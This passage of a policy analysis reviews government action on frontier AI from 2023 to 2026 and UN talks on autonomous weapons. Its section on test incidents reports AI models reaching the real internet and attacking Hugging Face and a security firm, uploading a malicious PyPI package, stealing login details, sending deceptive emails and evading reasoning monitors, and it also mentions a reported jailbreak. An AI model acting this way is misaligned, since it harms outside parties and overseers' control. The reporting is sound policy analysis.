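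Congress could fix several of the weaknesses. If enacted, Senator Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force would bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplied the model. Congress could also amend the 2018 law so that an openly stated contract term no longer counts as manipulation, which would address Henderson's concern without forcing the Pentagon to buy from anyone. It could also require usage logs and a quick dispute procedure in every military AI agreement, including other transaction agreements, so that a vendor could find out about a forbidden use in time to stop it.

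## What has prompted governments to act on frontier AI

The Anthropic dispute was about how the military may use a model it has bought. Governments have also had to decide whether companies may release frontier models, and who may check them before release. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on such questions only after a disaster, which implies that forecasts alone achieve little. A related worry is that governments will respond to an incident with only narrow or voluntary measures. The main decisions since 2023 allow a rough test of both claims.

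| Date | Decision | What prompted it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Foresight | Those developers, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Foresight | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe adopts an AI convention | Foresight | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
| May 2024 | Companies make safety commitments in Seoul | Foresight | Nobody, in law |
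| 2024–2025 | EU, California and New York pass laws covering frontier models | Foresight | Developers under each law |
| August 2025 | UN creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Foresight | Nobody |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Test results | Nobody else |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Test results | Federal agencies |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A reported way round their safeguards | Anthropic, for 18 days |
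| June 2026 | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Test results | Nobody, in law |
| August 2026 | Companies accept the review framework | The June order | Nobody, in law |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks begun in May, perhaps also the summer's incidents | Nobody, in law |
| November 2026 | Britain proposes a Manchester Compact | Mainly foresight | Nobody yet |

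"Foresight" here means acting on an expected danger. Much of the activity in 2026 instead began after researchers found in tests that a model could already do something dangerous, although nobody was known to have caused harm with it.

### Acting on forecasts, 2023 to 2025

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first AI safety summit because of harms that had not yet happened. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered the week before the summit, he warned that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons and that humans could even lose control of it, though he said people need not be "losing sleep" over that last risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged such risks but created no duties.

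Quartz reported that Sunak wanted to understand AI before regulating it, so binding regulation was never one of the summit's goals. But Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models, and several leading companies agreed to give deeper access to their models. The American institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was still testing models in 2026.

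Later summits were no more binding. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The New Delhi summit a year later concentrated more on spreading the benefits of AI. (Military AI has its own series of summits.)

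In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a treaty that requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Signatories take on its duties only by ratifying it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply its rules directly to private companies.

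In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 scientists summarise the evidence without recommending policies. Governments discuss AI at the dialogue, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Some national and state rules from this period did bind companies, and governments adopted them without a frontier model first causing a catastrophe. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York then passed their own laws on frontier models. The EU's AI Act also covers such models.

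### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to software developer Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic gave access to a small group including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) explained that these companies could use it to test their own products before attackers had anything similar.

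This was a voluntary decision by one company, and a rival could have released an equally capable model the next day. But it changed the debate in Washington. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already did so, which meant every major US developer now took part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Mythos may have hastened these agreements, but they extended a programme that CAISI had already used for more than 40 assessments.

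The link to Trump's executive order of 2 June is clearer. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reported that White House officials drafted it because of the risks posed by models such as Mythos. Trump had abruptly postponed an earlier version in late May. Lennett's (2026) *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* calls the two nearly identical, but they differed on one important point. NAM's *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the earlier draft would have asked companies to give the government up to 90 days to review a powerful new model.

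The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking might therefore not qualify. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

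### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later the government used a different law to impose a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. A directive on 12 June forbade it to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a publicly released version of the same model with more safeguards. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

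Public reports suggest that a US company warned senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the concern was that users could reach the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account, saying that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

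The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The department also treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had held for years, in published opinions, that using software over the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

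On 26 June the government let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

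In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. They feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without explanation.

The White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, then released the model widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials, whose technical capabilities he called "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

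### Tests that reached real systems

Until July, governments had mostly been reacting to what frontier models might do. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

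Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three break-ins, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four. The break-ins happened during security exercises in which Anthropic's models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

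Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model tried to get a phone number to register an email address. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service to open an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

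Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the exercise with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the exercise.

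Two more disclosures came in early August. Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after a similar misconfiguration. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. In this case, the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

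### What changed after the break-ins

Members of Congress reacted within days. By 23 July, some had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt a model, and six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, but neither the request nor the proposals were binding.

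On 4 August the White House met the main AI companies, which accepted a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June, with a 60-day deadline that fell on 1 August. He had also ordered "Gold Eagle", the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the administration unveiled in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The break-ins two weeks before the meeting therefore did not start either project, though they may have affected the details or made companies readier to agree.

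The administration has not published the framework. Nolan reports that it lets companies submit closed models for up to 30 days of review before release and apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. During the review, the company's staff may have limited access to the model. This would address one danger the summer's incidents exposed, since an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

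The incidents changed developers' practices more than they changed the law. Anthropic added tests modelled on the incidents, tightened the rules for outside testing partners, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. However, the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true. In a simulated version of that exercise, newer Claude models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Britain's institute began building stricter network controls.

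Governments and the public learned of these incidents from the organisations that had run the tests, sometimes months later. The incidents could therefore become focusing events only after those organisations disclosed them.

### Washington and Beijing

On 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while China called it the "AI Dialogue". The governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise closely match. Both governments committed to exchange views, but neither accepted a limit on its models.

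According to that article, the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. But *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. By 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, officials were planning talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). So the summer's break-ins cannot explain why the two governments were talking. They might explain the incident channel, which was new in September, but the announcements do not give a reason for it. Mythos came before the May summit and could have influenced both the dialogue and the channel.

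The modest result resembles what *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended in July, an exchange of technical practices with no negotiated deal. The paper noted that an earlier US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, while China, in its account, stressed keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that in a written statement, so other states have little to hold them to.

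### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. By 22 September, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he would use the role to seek a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and outlined it. People would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

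Burnham gave as his main reason a forecast that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, a warning he issued after speaking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. In the same announcement, he discussed a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably enabled. He responded to the attack by ordering an investigation and a review of every department's defences. These steps were less ambitious than the proposal he based on the forecast.

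The compact is still only an aim, and nothing in the announcement would make it legally binding. Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law would therefore depend on other governments. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China.

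### Do governments need an incident?

Most of the binding rules on AI developers since 2023 were made in anticipation of harm. After real break-ins in July 2026, the US government mostly continued work it had already begun. Incidents therefore do not, as a general rule, produce action where foresight fails to.

Mythos seems to have persuaded officials in the Trump administration whom forecasts had not, although public pressure before the midterm elections may have helped. Trump scrapped Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025, and his administration regarded AI regulation as a burden on innovation. Seventeen months later, he ordered a review of frontier models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the change as a move from a mandate to a voluntary framework.

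But with Mythos, a test result prompted governments to act, without an attack having to happen first. This is encouraging for supporters of if-then commitments, who want a failed safety test to trigger stricter rules. Because forecasts had led governments to found institutes in 2023, officials also had people who could examine the models when the evidence arrived.

The record is short and mostly American, and it provides little evidence of how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed people. The July break-ins caused limited damage, and the companies themselves reported them.

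### Voluntary, with a threat behind it

The second claim, that action after an incident is narrow or voluntary, fits Washington in 2026 fairly well. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, the review is optional, and the export controls applied to one company. But the summits were also voluntary, and they came from foresight rather than an incident. Who acted seems to matter more than what prompted them. Legislatures passed most of the lasting binding rules, while presidents and diplomats mostly made requests and declarations. The two US presidents who did bind developers relied on statutes written for other purposes. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 and Trump's Commerce Department used a 2018 export law, but neither president's measure lasted.

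With Congress stalled, federal AI policy came to consist largely of export controls, voluntary tests and procurement rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy". The voluntary parts may not be entirely optional. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, objects that the present arrangement hides decisions inside the national security system. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that delays a model was persuaded by the evidence or feared the kind of government action Anthropic faced.

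## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments had to improvise when frontier models began breaking into real systems, but they already had a forum for discussing autonomous weapons. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to start discussing these weapons in Geneva. By the end of 2026 they had a shared description of the weapons and a list of draft rules, but they had not decided whether to write a treaty.

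### How one state can stop the other 127

The CCW dates from 1980. It is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join. The obvious way to regulate autonomous weapons would be to add another protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal even if 127 states support it. Any party can also block procedural decisions. On 16 November 2026, Russia stopped the parties' review conference from adopting its agenda, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

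The veto also affects drafting, because a chair who expects an objection may remove the disputed wording in advance. On 3 September 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, told delegates that he had deleted a paragraph because of a disagreement over its verb. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing, among other things.

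States put up with this because the United States, Russia, China and India all take part. A rule they agreed to would cover many of the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons.

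In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This mandate let the experts write the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

In den Bosch collected proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore reopen a settled paragraph as late as the last night of the talks.

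The number of states ready to negotiate from the text grew from 42 in September 2025, when Brazil spoke for them, to more than 70 a year later. But the diplomats had little time together. The group met formally for only 30 days in three years. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records, and delegates skipped the general debate. The need for consensus is therefore only part of the reason for the slow progress. In September 2026 the United States itself proposed more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions.

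On 4 September, the final day, In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called delegates back at 7:30 p.m. They adopted the report that night.

### What the experts agreed

The report begins by describing the weapons it covers. In den Bosch said on the record, in a transcript published by the United Nations, that he understood this paragraph to mean a weapon counts because of what it can do. The group had considered but not adopted descriptions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone like the Altius would therefore seem to count if it can find and attack targets on its own, even if the army using it says that an operator always makes the final decision.

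In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen themselves. The exception applies, for example, if an officer sees six tanks at a crossroads and sends a munition to destroy those six. It does not apply if the officer sends the munition to destroy any tank it finds in the valley, because the software then determines which objects are tanks and which of them to hit.

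When he presented the report to the parties the following week, In den Bosch described four other groups of elements:

- The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, with related prohibitions. In the July draft, one of these barred a weapon's use if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as that law requires.
- People must exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with the law. Italy noted that they may do so directly or indirectly.
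- States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, from development to use, and it must be possible to understand its likely effects in different circumstances.
- People and states remain responsible and accountable for what the weapons do.

Several governments said the text had become weaker in the final week. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment. France listed four gaps, including how to test these weapons and whether a weapon may change the limits of its own mission. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said the report left out some of the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

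Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new duties. It said that "must" in the report only restates the obligations each state already has, that human control and judgment set no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria joined the consensus because it wanted such a treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which fits the two states' opposing aims.

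The description of the weapons is probably the group's biggest achievement, since states had failed to agree on one for a decade. The prohibitions seem to add much less, because they mostly repeat the existing law of war.

### The Red Cross's two-part rule

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter rules since 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only with limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, and only if a person could supervise the weapon and switch it off.

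The September text partly covers unpredictable weapons but does not ban targeting people. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to add such a ban. It would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. A munition that looks for tanks would not be banned merely because tanks have crews.

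The ICRC doubts that an army could use anti-personnel autonomous weapons in realistic combat without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon would have to detect the change in time. The ICRC also sees a risk that police forces will use these weapons and that armed groups will acquire them.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of how someone uses them, and later stop being so. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon programmed while the bus carried soldiers could strike it when it is carrying civilians again. The rolling text still contained this limit in December 2025, but by July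 the draft no longer did.

Two existing weapons show how the rule would work. Phalanx is an American gun that protects ships by automatically shooting at incoming missiles. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then crashes into it.

| Part of the rule | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Mostly, since it fires at fast objects approaching the ship | Less so, since its target depends on which radars are switched on |
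| Targets people | No | No |
| Type of target | Missiles and aircraft | Military radars, if it can tell them from civilian ones |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | A wide area that it searches alone |
| Duration | While the crew has it in automatic mode | Up to several hours |
| Supervision | The crew can stop it | None after launch in the original design |
| Likely result | Allowed | Allowed only with a smaller area, a shorter search and a way to call it off |

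Phalanx would probably be legal under the ICRC's rule, though it can make mistakes. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoys released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri. Harpy would need changes, or orders confining it to a place and time with no civilian radar nearby. If an engineer replaced Harpy's radar seeker with software that recognised soldiers, no limit on area or time would make it legal.

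The ban on targeting people is the most disputed part. Russia thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and software might one day recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier. If so, the ban would lead to more deaths on the battlefield. But better software would not resolve the ICRC's concern about police forces and armed groups, and might make it worse, because they would find a more accurate weapon more attractive.

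### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Most governments had already described their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations also transcribed:

| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | A mandate of several years with more meetings; at the conference, voluntary norms instead of a treaty |
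| Russia | More talks in the CCW, no new restrictions, and each state free to choose its own form of human control |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support that drew on legal, military and technical experts |
| France | Preferably a mandate to negotiate, but another if that was needed for consensus |
| India | Enough time for further discussion, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
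| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |

Switzerland also wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining it with political commitments. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, promised to run it impartially. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle anything. Panama suggested that if states insisted on such a mandate, they should meet for no more than five days.

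The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. JURIST reported that the United States and Russia had opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

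The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate lets the experts write the complete text of an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. But a state that opposes a treaty can still refuse to make the text binding once it is finished.

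Leaving the legal form open could help delegates agree on the content without first settling whether it belongs in a treaty. It could also weaken the content, because a government that suspects a text may become binding has a reason to dilute it now. Turkey's statement in September was an attempt to prevent the text from becoming binding. The text may end up strict enough to be useful only if its opponents are confident that it will stay voluntary.

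The parties also left open whether to ban weapons that target people, when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it, and how much human involvement counts as control.

### What 98 states and 166 votes mean

Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST described the same count more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, and a government that is open to negotiations may still reject the result.

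The 98 states may also not all be among the CCW's 128 parties, because the campaign's counts can include states outside the convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) made a narrower count of states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. It found over 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have won large majorities at the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one, 3 voted against and 15 abstained. It set up consultations in New York open to every UN member. Voting for it meant supporting further talks, and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution with 156 votes in favour and five against, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents.

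UN General Assembly resolutions pass by majority and do not bind states to a weapons treaty. The votes are good evidence that most governments want international work on autonomous weapons. They give little indication of how many would accept a ban on targeting people, and even less of how many would ratify one.

### Voluntary rules

The United States says it prefers voluntary norms and has some of its own. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Weapons like Phalanx are exempt if an operator supervises them and they defend a ship or base against objects such as missiles. A new weapon like Harpy would normally need approval, as would one that targeted people. The ICRC would forbid weapons that target people, but the directive allows officials to approve them.

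The directive is more detailed than the Geneva text on who must approve a weapon and what tests it must pass, and it took effect immediately. But it covers only one military, and a president can order it rewritten, as Trump did in June 2026.

The US-led political declaration of November 2023 extends some of these practices to other countries. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off those that behave unexpectedly. The February 2023 version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text. The declaration is weakest where an arms race is most likely, because Russia and China have not endorsed it.

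A separate series of summits deals with responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and the United States and China did not sign.

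The A Coruña document created no legal duty, yet it attracted fewer signatures than its predecessors, and the United States, which had signed before, did not sign it. This counts against the argument that voluntary rules are the realistic way to involve the big powers. The summits may still help armies that want to be careful exchange practices, but their record gives no reason to expect that a voluntary text from Geneva would change how other armies behave.

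### Weapons in use while diplomats talk

When the experts finished, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Particular cases are harder to establish. UN investigators described Kargu-2 drones in Libya's 2020 fighting, which took place more than three years after the expert group was set up. Russia's V2U appeared in February 2025, while In den Bosch was still revising his text.

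In both cases the evidence that no person chose the target is incomplete. The Kargu-2's maker disputes the claim, and the source on the V2U is Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Investigators who recover a wrecked drone can find its camera, its chip and perhaps its software, but they usually cannot tell whether an operator was watching when it struck, because the same drone may work with or without one.

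Drones in Ukraine also use software for the last part of an attack. An operator chooses a vehicle, and the drone keeps following it even if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are much better documented, but most seem to fall outside the experts' description because a person has picked the target. If a software update let a drone choose another vehicle after losing the first, it would fit the description, perhaps without looking any different.

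The record suggests that states drafting rules in 2027 and 2028 will be regulating weapons some armies already have, though it doesn't prove that fully autonomous attacks on people are common. Each army that comes to rely on these weapons gains a reason to resist strict rules.

### Whether to leave the CCW

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, through the General Assembly, where a majority decides, or among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. No single state could then veto a ban on targeting people or a rule restricting targets to military objects. States that join could also agree not to help others make or use the prohibited weapons, which might affect arms exports and joint operations with allies.

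The United States and Russia would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and perhaps India, Israel, Turkey and China would too. A treaty among states with no plans to build these weapons would change little on the battlefield at first. Even some supporters of binding rules want to stay in the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned in the same speech against moving the talks, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also fear competing sets of rules, and Russia calls discussion elsewhere "counterproductive".

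Article 8 of the convention may offer a way to put more pressure on opponents. It allows a majority of the parties to have a conference called to consider a new protocol. Panama drew attention to the article and said a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had listed it as an option. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 ready to negotiate. That margin is thin, and parties ready to negotiate from a text might not support such a conference. The conference would still be expected to adopt a protocol by consensus, so Article 8 could start negotiations without removing the veto at the end.

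How much states would lose by leaving the CCW depends on what it can achieve. If the United States and Russia accepted real limits on targets, area and duration, even in a voluntary text, their participation would be worth substantial compromise. If the text only repeats the existing law of war, they will have accepted nothing new, and the other states will have given up a stricter treaty to keep them in the talks. The limit on targets disappeared from the draft in the first half of 2026, which is a bad sign, though the two-year mandate gives supporters of the limit a chance to restore it.

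Supporters don't have to choose yet between the CCW and an outside treaty. They could draft the treaty while the CCW's experts work, and announce that they will open it for signature if the CCW produces nothing binding by the end of 2028. Opponents would then have to weigh a protocol they had helped to write against a treaty written without them. The threat would work only if enough governments believed it, and South Africa's warning suggests that supporters have not yet agreed to make it.

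## Technologies limited before they were widely used

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have limited a weapon in advance once before, in their 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which campaigners cite as a model for autonomous weapons. States had earlier tried to limit bombing from the air, nuclear weapons in orbit and germ weapons, and in the 1970s biologists restricted some of their own experiments. The results range from a ban that lapsed within a few years to one that seems to have held for nearly 60.

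### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. They knew balloons well, and they gave up very little by agreeing. Austria had floated bombs towards Venice in 1849 with hardly any effect, and nobody could steer a balloon well enough to aim from it.

Delegates at first favoured a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs from a drifting balloon would fall on civilians, but that a steerable craft might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle and so shorten it. The declaration had no system for checking compliance, and nobody had much reason to break it while it lasted.

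The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from the air expired on schedule, soon after the Wright brothers had flown. Governments renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join, and it applied only to wars in which every side had joined. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Belgian and British cities in the First World War. Later limits on bombing also failed, as did the 1899 declaration against gas shells, which had no expiry date. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that states held back at first but found the rules hard to follow given how aircraft actually fought.

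Crozier's time limit is a good answer to the worry that early rules rest on guesses, but it also meant the ban ended at about the time it would have started to matter.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

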